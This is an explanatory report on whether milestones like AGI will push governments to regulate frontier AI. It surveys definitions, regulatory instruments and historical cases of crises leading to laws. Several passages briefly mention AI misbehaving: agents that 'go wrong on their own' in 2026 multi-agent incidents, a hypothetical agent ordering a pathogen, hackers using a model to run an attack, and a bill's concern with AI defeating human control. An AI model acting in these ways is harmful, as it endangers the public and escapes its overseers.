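# Government regulation of advanced AI, and whether milestones such as AGI will force governments to act

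## What it means to regulate advanced AI, and what counts as a capability milestone

Government regulation of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) covers the laws, executive orders and official agreements that governments use to try to control how companies build, test and release the most capable AI systems. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make most of these systems. Governments disagree about which models to cover, what to require of developers and whether to act before serious harm occurs. Many people expect this disagreement to end once AI reaches some unmistakable level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), because governments will then have no choice but to regulate it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "general intelligence" means and what counts as regulation.

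### Frontier models, AGI and superintelligence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer a medical question and draft a contract, while older AI programs each did one job. The models that qualify change as better ones come out, and legal definitions vary, often relying on the amount of computing power used in training.

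Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but there is little agreement on a more precise definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions in current use. (Language models drafted most of this report from the research organization RAND, and the researchers directed and checked the work.) OpenAI's founding charter ties AGI to "most economically valuable work". A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every mental task. Another depends only on AI's effects, such as a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution.

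Milestones that sound nearly alike can get very different forecasts. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put even odds on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but their median estimate for the full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later.

There is no agreed test for AGI, although several have been proposed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra against proposals ranging from Alan Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. A model's score on a single test can also depend on the software used to run it. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.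 ARC Prize, which evaluated the model, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Human ability is a difficult standard to use for AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks count or how to combine them. That seems right mathematically, but lawmakers routinely set arbitrary thresholds, and an AGI test could be another. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues propose one such test. They divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten domains drawn from the psychology of intelligence and score AI systems on each. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, though they warn that a single total can mislead.

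The lack of anyone with the authority to choose a test for general intelligence is a bigger problem than the lack of a test. More evidence about AI systems will not necessarily help. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that when a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model in 2023, critics largely agreed with the team about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

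At the launch of Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" while conceding that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". The term had once been a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer was, and *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concluded that it had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, but neither man named a test for it. Other experts think AGI arrived earlier or has yet to arrive. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models, and Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's systems need.

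Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work, but US federal agencies are now supposed to use "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI of every kind. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on September 29 that President Trump had ordered the replacement of the term "artificial intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, 2026, *AI by any other name?*), but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A federal announcement about "super intelligence" may therefore concern any AI system.

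Congress has not distinguished clearly between AGI and superintelligence either. A defense law of December 2025 set up a Pentagon committee to plan for AGI without defining the term. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier draft defined it as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". A U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, uses almost the same test as one part of its definition of superintelligence, which also requires long stretches of autonomous work and a potential capacity for self-modification that could defeat human control.

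The AI systems of December 2026 are very capable, but unevenly so. Astra scores 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, but 41.4% on the AutomationBench test. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger, unreleased model generated the proof and that Astra then formalized and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when AGI Society described it on September 10. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in the first days of December the National Security Agency called for "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

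### The instruments, from mildest to strictest

Strictly speaking, a government regulates when it imposes a binding rule, which is a legal duty with a penalty for breach. The debate over AI also takes in softer measures. In rough order of strictness, the main instruments are:

1. Voluntary commitments: companies promise to test, share or hold back their models, and face no legal penalty if they break the promise.
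2. Disclosure: developers must publish how they assess and limit the dangers of their models.
3. Incident reporting: developers must tell an agency, usually within a set time, when something goes wrong.
4. Outside audits: independent experts check a company's models and safety practices against a standard.
5. Government testing: a public body examines the model itself, ideally before release.
6. Liability: a developer must pay for harm that its model causes.
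7. Licensing: nobody may release a model, or in stricter versions train one, without government approval.
8. Emergency halt orders: an official can stop the release or use of a model at once.
9. Limits on chips or on pace: the government restricts the hardware that training requires, or caps how fast capabilities may grow.

The order is only rough. Liability rules, for example, don't require a company to do anything in advance, but one large judgment could cost it more than years of complying with a licensing scheme.

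A measure can also look strict on paper and have no legal force. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that a presidential order in June 2026 asked but did not require companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) covers an accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September, which *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Hashim and his co-authors think that a licensing bill now in the Senate would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that companies can face something close to licensing even without a licensing statute.

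An audit is only as good as the standard it applies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that a key open question for any legal duty is what auditors should check besides a company's own policies and existing regulations. If they checked only the company's policy, a lax policy would make the audit easy to pass. The paper also warns against giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified people, which it expects would leave almost everyone worse off. The choice of standard is now a practical question because the Super Intelligence Force, whose formation CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

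A company may fear that reporting an incident will hand evidence to its critics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which favors a "trust but verify" approach, cites the example of aviation, where a long-standing reporting system offers some immunity to people who come forward. The report also raises the possibility of reporting fatigue.

The strictest forms of regulation depend on one another. Regulators who license training runs need a way to catch developers who ignore the rule, and they can use control over advanced chips because the chips are scarce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to make access to the newest chips conditional on joining the oversight scheme, so that a developer who stayed outside would struggle to train a frontier model. The newest idea in American bills is to limit the pace of capability growth. One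 draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, set such limits, and so in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Few specialists expect a government to pick only one item from the list. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) predicts that effective regulation will depend more on instruments that fit together than on one exhaustive statute. This seems plausible because audits can check what companies disclose, and incident reports can reveal problems the audits missed.

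### Four kinds of event

When people say that AGI will force governments to act, they are often thinking of events that are not advances in capability. They conflate at least four different things.

A capability milestone is a point at which AI can do something important that it could not do before, whether or not anyone is harmed. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. The first probably happens inside a company. For example, by OpenAI's account, an unreleased model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and the public learned of the proof because the company chose to disclose it. A milestone cannot force a government to act if nobody outside the company knows about it. Milestones other than AGI also matter, since AI could become dangerous in hacking or biology well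 before it is general.

An incident is when something goes wrong. People in the field call an incident a warning shot if it stops short of catastrophe but shows outsiders that a danger is real. An incident need not involve any new capability, because an older model with careless safeguards can cause one. Unlike a benchmark score, an incident gives politicians a story with a date and often a victim.

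A public warning by insiders changes what outsiders believe, even if nothing new has happened. Giella reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in late 2026 that superintelligence was coming soon and urged leaders not to permit a "handover" of society to AI. Whistleblowers also issue such warnings, but they may reveal facts that a company has withheld, while an executive mostly offers a judgment. An executive's warning also deserves some skepticism because it can advertise the product's power.

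Economic disruption, meaning lost jobs or upheaval in whole industries, normally comes last. Productivity gains from electric power came two to four decades after American factories adopted it. AI may move much faster, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but the gap between capability and disruption can still be wide. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. Disruption also calls for different remedies. Governments can adjust retraining and unemployment insurance as the labor market changes, but rules about dangerous capabilities have to track the capabilities themselves, because it may be too late to act once they are widely deployed.

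Lawmakers also combine these categories. The U.S. Senate bill mentioned above defines an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control over an AI system, a threat to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets". An agency using that definition would have to classify an uncontrolled AI system and mass layoffs as the same kind of incident.

The difference shows up in what people cite when they ask for laws. On September 16, 2026, thirteen days after Brockman's remarks, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the Senate to demand binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and multiple whistleblower accounts, and did not mention AGI. One letter proves little about what moves senators, but the groups had every reason to use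 the strongest argument available.

### Three versions of the claim

"AGI will force governments to regulate" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest version of the claim that milestones will force governments to act is that they push AI up the political agenda. One can check this against hearings, speeches, polls and the number of bills. A stronger version is that milestones lead to binding rules, meaning legal duties that are in force and carry penalties, rather than just bills or pledges. The strongest version is that governments will adopt rules that fit the danger, and that officials will be able to enforce them before the danger arrives. This version matters to anyone who offers the claim as a reason not to worry.

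Evidence for weaker versions of the claim that governments will act is not evidence for the stronger ones. In early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, which is good evidence of attention, but none had become law. Most measures in the strictest bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues admire the bill but call this delay its biggest problem. Its passage would strongly support the claim that governments will adopt binding rules, but those rules could still prove inadequate.

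The word "force" creates a problem for all three because it implies that the milestone causes the response, and that governments would not have acted otherwise. Timing alone cannot show this. Astra's release, the advocates' letter, the White House accord and the announcement of the Super Intelligence Force all fell within about a month of one another, after a summer of incidents, so someone who believes in any one of the four causes can find support in the sequence.

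There is some evidence that the right response to a milestone will not be obvious when it arrives, although the word "force" also suggests that it will be. In 2024 wargames about AGI, participants' policy recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

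## How crises turn into laws in other fields

Since the 1980s, political scientists have tried to explain why governments leave a problem alone for years and then pass a major law on it within months. Three especially influential theories differ on what sets off a sudden change, but none treats a shock as sufficient.

### Kingdon's three streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government, the political scientist John Kingdon described lawmaking as three "streams" of activity that run more or less independently. He rejected the view that officials notice a problem, experts work out the options and politicians then pick the best one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) set out his model in *Multiple streams analysis*. In the problem stream, issues compete for the attention of policymakers, who can follow only a few at a time. In the policy stream,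 officials, academics and lobbyists spend years drafting proposals and softening them until they look workable and acceptable. The politics stream covers the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. A major change needs all three to come together during a short "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone can use them.

Attention shifts much faster than anyone can write a good proposal, so the proposal usually has to exist before the crisis. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" are people with a favorite solution who wait for a suitable problem.

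Kingdon's theory mostly predicts delay when a problem grows gradually. Worsening statistics can create an opportunity for new policy, but they often need what he called "a little push", such as a disaster. A sudden shock should bring a burst of attention, which will probably fade unless the shock confirms a worry that people already had. The shock leads to a law only if a proposal is ready and the people in power want it.

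The American drug law of 1962 fits this pattern well. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before its maker withdrew it there in November 1961. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more safety data. The company seeking approval had given samples to American doctors, but only a small number of American children were harmed. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, largely about high prices, and his bill was in trouble when the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments that October. They required companies to prove with controlled studies that a new drug works, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling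 it. Previously, a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object in time.

Thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it was unsafe, and a 1938 law already required companies to submit evidence of safety. Congress responded to the safety scare with a rule about effectiveness, in large part because that rule was already in Kefauver's bill. His provisions on patents and prices, which he cared about a great deal, didn't survive. The law turned out to be important anyway, but a crisis can lead legislators to pass whatever proposal is ready.

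More recent American laws also drew on proposals written before the crisis. The newsletter writer gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, points out that the 2008 bank rescue drew on a plan the Treasury had drafted months earlier, and that the PATRIOT Act, passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks, relied on surveillance proposals that officials had previously failed to get passed. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, Congress took until 2022 to require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. That law drew heavily on recommendations a federal commission had published nine months before the hack became public. In all three cases, the text that became law came through relationships inside government, which is discouraging for outside advocates who hope to offer a proposal once a crisis starts.

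Kingdon's theory is more useful as a checklist than for forecasting, because when a shock produces no law, analysts can nearly always say afterwards that one of the streams was missing. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count over 30,000 citations of his book in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, but concede that many of the studies applying the theory lack rigor and define its terms inconsistently.

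### Punctuated equilibrium

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that Kingdon's theory has trouble explaining why policy in most areas hardly changes for long periods. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made this stability the starting point of their own theory, punctuated equilibrium, in 1993.

Their explanation is that Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to small communities of specialists. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call such a community a "policy monopoly" when a single interest dominates it and a simple, attractive image protects it. Civilian nuclear power had such a monopoly while Americans associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. A monopoly counteracts pressure for change much as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room.

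The monopoly can collapse when the image changes. Opponents of nuclear power drew attention to accidents and environmental damage, which gave outsiders a reason to get involved. Newcomers usually want change, and each one makes it easier for others to join, so the pressure grows. The newcomers also tend to set up new agencies and rules, which remain after the public has lost interest.

On this theory, the size of the response need not match the size of the event. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a pile of sand that grows slowly, grain by grain. Most grains have little effect, but eventually one starts a landslide. Gradual change can therefore produce a sudden law after a long period of seeming to have no effect. A single shock too big to ignore can also produce a law, but it can fail to, because reform is often weakened at the point of decision even after an issue has reached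 the top of the agenda.

Baumgartner and colleagues use American crime policy in the late 1960s as their example of a build-up. Crime was rising and many cities had riots. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. They decline to say which of the three trends was the main cause, since each reinforced the others.

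The theory doesn't predict when a landslide will happen, but it does give reason to doubt the common inference that a sixth incident will produce no law because the first five produced none.

### Focusing events

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for anything from a disaster to a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland gave the term a definition that researchers could test. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, his definition of a potential focusing event has four parts:

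1. It is sudden and relatively rare.
2. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm in the future.
3. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community.
4. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get. The definition does not require actual harm, so a near miss or even a demonstration could in principle qualify. A capability that a company does not disclose would not meet the fourth part of the definition.

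Birkland's standard example of a crisis that led to a law is the *Exxon Valdez* spill of March 1989, when a tanker spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, but in August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required double hulls on new tankers, raised shipowners' liability and made companies plan for the worst spill they could cause.

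Gradual problems often rise up the agenda over time, without a single moment of alarm. In public health, for example, officials usually learn of a danger as the numbers mount. But DeLeo and colleagues note that swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 got worse so fast that governments reacted much as they would to a sudden disaster. They also cite research finding that policy windows tend to open when experience of a problem accumulates, not after a single event, which fits the sandpile comparison better than the popular idea of a wake-up call.

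The evidence for the theory is strongest on attention. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. In a later conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) calls his earlier theory "rather mechanistic" and at best incomplete. He now argues that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but are not guaranteed to change anything. A large event also becomes a symbol that each side interprets to suit itself. Opponents of a new rule can simply slow the process until the alarm fades and people start to notice the costs.

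Even when a disaster leads to a new law, the law may change little. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many of these laws just give more money to existing programs, without requiring any check on whether the programs work.

### Three global crises compared

The most direct attempt to apply this history to AI comes from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that binding international rules on AI have stalled and may need a crisis to get moving. They looked at three earlier crises and identified four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to effective governance:

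- **Framing:** whether people see the event as an isolated failure or as a shared threat that calls for an exceptional response.
- **Authority:** whether somebody can make decisions quickly and have others accept them.
- **Existing pathways:** whether there are already laws, forums or emergency procedures through which to act. Crises speed these up but rarely create them.
- **Incentives:** whether enough of the powerful players gain from the reform to keep it in place afterwards.

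The financial crisis of 2007–08 rated highly on all four. Every major economy had failing banks and frozen credit at the same time, and economists understood how the trouble spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. The United States passed the Dodd–Frank Act, regulators agreed on the Basel III rules for how much capital banks must hold, and the Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker body. Under one of the new rules, regulators score the world's largest banks and automatically put those above a threshold under closer supervision. Chatham House adds that poorer countries had little say in the new rules, though the crisis had hurt them too.

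WannaCry was a much smaller shock. In May 2017 this malicious software locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded a ransom. It disrupted over a third of the trusts that run England's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. Britain then centralized its response to cyberattacks, which was easier because it had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre whose expertise others trusted. Very little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction.

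COVID-19 was by far the largest of these crises, with more than 7 million officially recorded deaths, but Chatham House concludes that it produced few or no lasting international mechanisms. It gives several reasons. Governments disagreed about where the virus came from and blamed one another. Expert advice became politically divisive, and misinformation spread easily where people didn't trust officials. Countries competed for vaccines instead of sharing them. The World Health Organization (WHO) was already weak and had no means of enforcement.

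That conclusion is a little harsh. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, which the newsletter The Option Space describes as the first legally binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness. But the agreement took more than three years to negotiate and left the sharing of pathogens unresolved. Nobody has direct power to enforce it, and the United States is not part of it. COVID-19 is also a poor test of what shocks can do. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it wasn't really a focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, and it had no single location.

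Three cases are too few to establish that the four factors matter, particularly since the researchers chose the cases already knowing how each had turned out. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that the worst crisis gets the strongest response. According to Chatham House, past crises often produced some kind of governance, but it was not reliably good.

### Chernobyl and two other reactor accidents

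Nuclear accidents can be compared more closely, because the technology and the main international institution stayed the same. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, on September 26, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a country to promptly tell others about an accident whose radiation could cross its borders, including when and where it happened and what radioactive material escaped. The other sets out how countries can request and provide help.

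People who expect a shock to produce international rules like to cite this example, and the conventions were agreed remarkably quickly for the Cold War. The Option Space attributes the speed largely to the IAEA, which had technical experts and treaty drafters and already counted the Soviet Union as a member. But the conventions required little. They addressed the Soviet silence, which had angered neighboring countries, and did not cover reactor design. They also carry no penalties. A government could accept them at almost no cost to its own nuclear industry.

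A near miss can change regulation in the country where it happens without leading to a treaty, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did in March 1979. Very little radiation escaped and none of it did noticeable damage abroad, so other governments treated the accident as an American problem. Around 140,000 people left the area. The federal regulator tightened its rules on training and emergency planning, and the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, which became the model for an international one after Chernobyl.

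The theories have more trouble explaining Fukushima. The 2011 accident in Japan got the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was still in place, but its members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. A severe accident and a capable institution were not enough to produce a binding agreement, perhaps because the obvious gap in international law had already been filled, or because Japan's neighbors felt less threatened.

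### How often shocks lead to laws

Famous cases are a biased sample, since people remember the spill that led to the Oil Pollution Act and forget the spills that changed nothing. A few studies avoid this bias by counting every shock of a certain kind.

The broadest of these studies found no effect. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries' records of floods, storms and other natural disasters with their progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, such as early warning systems. Each country rated its own progress from 1 to 5. About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. This held when the researchers measured severity by deaths,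 economic losses or the number of people affected, and when they took account of national income. Individual countries still differed a lot. Chile and Japan both had unusually costly disasters, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly moved.

I would not lean too hard on that null result.

Governments were grading themselves, and a four-year gap is short for a new policy. A country that floods every few years may also learn little from one more flood, but it might learn more from a new kind of disaster.

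American gun laws show how little can change after a crisis when opposition is organized. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a bill to expand background checks got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Congress passed no significant gun law until June 2022, after another school massacre in Uvalde, Texas. That law was fairly narrow. It tightened checks on buyers under 21 and funded state programs. Stanford Law School's *After Fatal School Shootings, Campaign Cash Surges—and Congress Stays Stuck* describes one likely reason for the inaction. Researchers matched 25 years of campaign finance data to every fatal school shooting since 2000. They found that after a shooting, groups on both sides quickly put money into the closest House races, where their contributions often cancel each other out.

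The states were more active. Poliquin, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his co-authors collected more than 20,000 firearm bills from the 50 states between 1990 and 2014, nearly 3,200 of which became law. Legislatures considered 15% more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state, a real but moderate increase. Some of the laws loosened restrictions on guns, so legislation that follows a crisis does not always tighten regulation.

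Hurricanes seem to influence individual politicians. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2018) found that members of Congress whose districts had been hit by a hurricane were more likely to support environmental regulation the following year, and that the change lasted. It came mainly from members with safe seats or strong environmental records, and their support for regulation lost them votes at the next election.

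Together, the counts support the claim that shocks raise attention and the number of proposals, but they give much less support to the claim that shocks usually lead to binding rules.

### Rules that came before the harm

All of these cases involve an event that hurt people or nearly did, but a capability milestone such as AGI need not hurt anyone. Governments have occasionally restricted a technology because of what it could do, though the two best-known examples give less reason than they seem to for expecting the same response to AGI.

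Nuclear power seems to be a clear case of a government regulating an industry before it had an accident. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, more than five years before any reactor generated electricity. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, gave the government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor, and made information about that material secret by default. Private companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954.

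Atomic bombs had killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki a year before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, so lawmakers already knew what the technology could do. The government had also developed it in secret and at its own expense, so no established industry stood to lose from public control. The act shows that a government can impose extremely strict rules in anticipation of future harm, but it followed a catastrophe that nobody would want to repeat.

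Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, had harmed nobody when Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues in 1974 to pause certain experiments. They feared creating dangerous microbes. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions that depended on the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

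Here a new capability did lead to restrictions before any harm, but they were weaker than a law. The NIH guidelines applied to researchers who received NIH funding, and the main penalty was losing it, so private companies could choose whether to follow them. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none of them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass a binding ordinance that year, which applied to Harvard and MIT. The NIH relaxed its guidelines as fears of an accident faded.

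The scientists also started the process themselves, when few of them had commercial interests in the technique. gabsherm doubts that AI developers could cooperate in the same way while competing for enormous profits.

In international law, The Option Space mentions two treaties that governments negotiated before any major disaster, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The space treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the two superpowers accepted it when neither had much to gain from putting them there. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required more of industry. Two chemists had described the danger in 1974, but governments agreed to the protocol only after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. By then a United Nations body had prepared the negotiations and, according to The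 Option Space, the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Few people could have pointed to anyone the hole had injured, so its discovery came about as close as any event in this history to a milestone that moved governments to act without a disaster. It followed eleven years of argument over the science.

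## The argument that AGI will force governments to act, and the objections

The ozone agreement came more than a decade after the first scientific warning. People who expect AGI to force governments to act usually have something much faster in mind, closer to a wartime mobilization. They seldom set out the whole argument, but it rests on four premises:

1. Sufficiently capable AI has large consequences for national security.
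2. Governments will notice those consequences in time to respond.
3. Governments already have the legal power to control AI companies, or can quickly get it.
4. They will use that power.

Each premise is fairly plausible, but even together they don't show that governments will regulate AI. An alarmed and powerful government might restrain AI companies, but it might also subsidize them, buy shares in them or take them over.

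### Capable AI affects national security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government control in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a startup develop superintelligence. He thought superintelligence would probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He therefore predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into some form of government project, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still separate companies.

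A narrower version of the premise doesn't depend on superintelligence. In 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Mythos was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly, and gave access only to selected organizations, mostly those responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company that restricts a model this way has already conceded the main reason for state control, because it is no longer treating the model as an ordinary product. The article also mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

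Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons that often accompanies this premise, noting that his company's chips also run video games and medical imaging and that he recommends them to his family. Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and that Boeing built bombers before it built airliners. Huang has a point about the analogy, but to act, a government only needs to think that a rival's hackers would benefit from a better model, which is hard to dispute after Mythos.

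### Governments will notice

Aschenbrenner agrees with skeptics that Washington is slow, but he thinks it moves very fast once a threat seems close enough. In late February 2020, few American officials treated COVID-19 as an emergency. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending, more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started badly. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and an American committee later ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

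These examples make the argument look a little stronger than it is. People were already dying of COVID-19 in March 2020, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Neither example shows how a government at peace responds to a capability that has not yet hurt anyone.

The atomic bomb is still a useful precedent in one respect, because a few scientists persuaded a few officials in secret, without any involvement from the public. Defense and intelligence agencies employ people to look for threats of this kind and may recognize one long before voters do. Something similar seems to have happened in 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that a White House office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

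Most objections to this premise concern the wider public. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the policy writer Anton Leicht addresses campaigners who admit their proposals have no chance today but expect a shock to change that. He gives several reasons why the shock might not come, or why people might not recognize it.

Good safeguards could prevent the small disasters that many people expect to come first. Capable models could help with serious crimes, but developers train them to refuse and try to detect misuse, which should stop most amateurs. The people who get past these safeguards will tend to be determined and well funded, so the first serious harm could be very large. This argument seems right about deliberate misuse, but it applies less well to AI agents that go wrong on their own, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed.

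Near misses attract little attention. Leicht's examples include a test that catches an unreliable model before release, and a seller who grows suspicious at the last moment when an AI agent tries to order a pathogen. If a catastrophe becomes more likely each year without the smaller accidents getting worse, the public record could look reassuring until the catastrophe happens. Three Mile Island was a near miss that did change American regulation, but unlike Leicht's examples, it drove many people from their homes.

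Job losses may come too gradually to shock anyone. Leicht imagines consulting and software firms hiring slightly fewer people each year, with no deserted towns for journalists to visit. Displaced workers may eventually become numerous enough to swing elections, but by then it will be too late for policies meant to prepare for the change. Governments do respond to gradual problems, so the objection is mainly that they would respond too late.

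Investigators may also fail to trace a disaster to AI while the public is still paying attention. A cyberattack that relied on AI to cause a blackout could look like the work of an unusually skilled gang. The government would respond with new security rules for utilities long before anyone asked what tools the gang had used.

Tracing a pandemic to AI would be even harder, since scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which applies seven tests to possible AI disasters, considers whether a developer's records could show that AI was involved. The developer might not have kept the conversations, and the culprit might have spread the work over several accounts and models. A developer that found the evidence might prefer to hide it.

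Cyberattacks can be easier to trace to AI. Investigators of a breach at nine Mexican government agencies saw code changing too fast for a human programmer. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model to run most of an operation. Leicht suggests that policy organizations invest in tracing harms to AI quickly, which would be useful even if nobody were counting on a shock.

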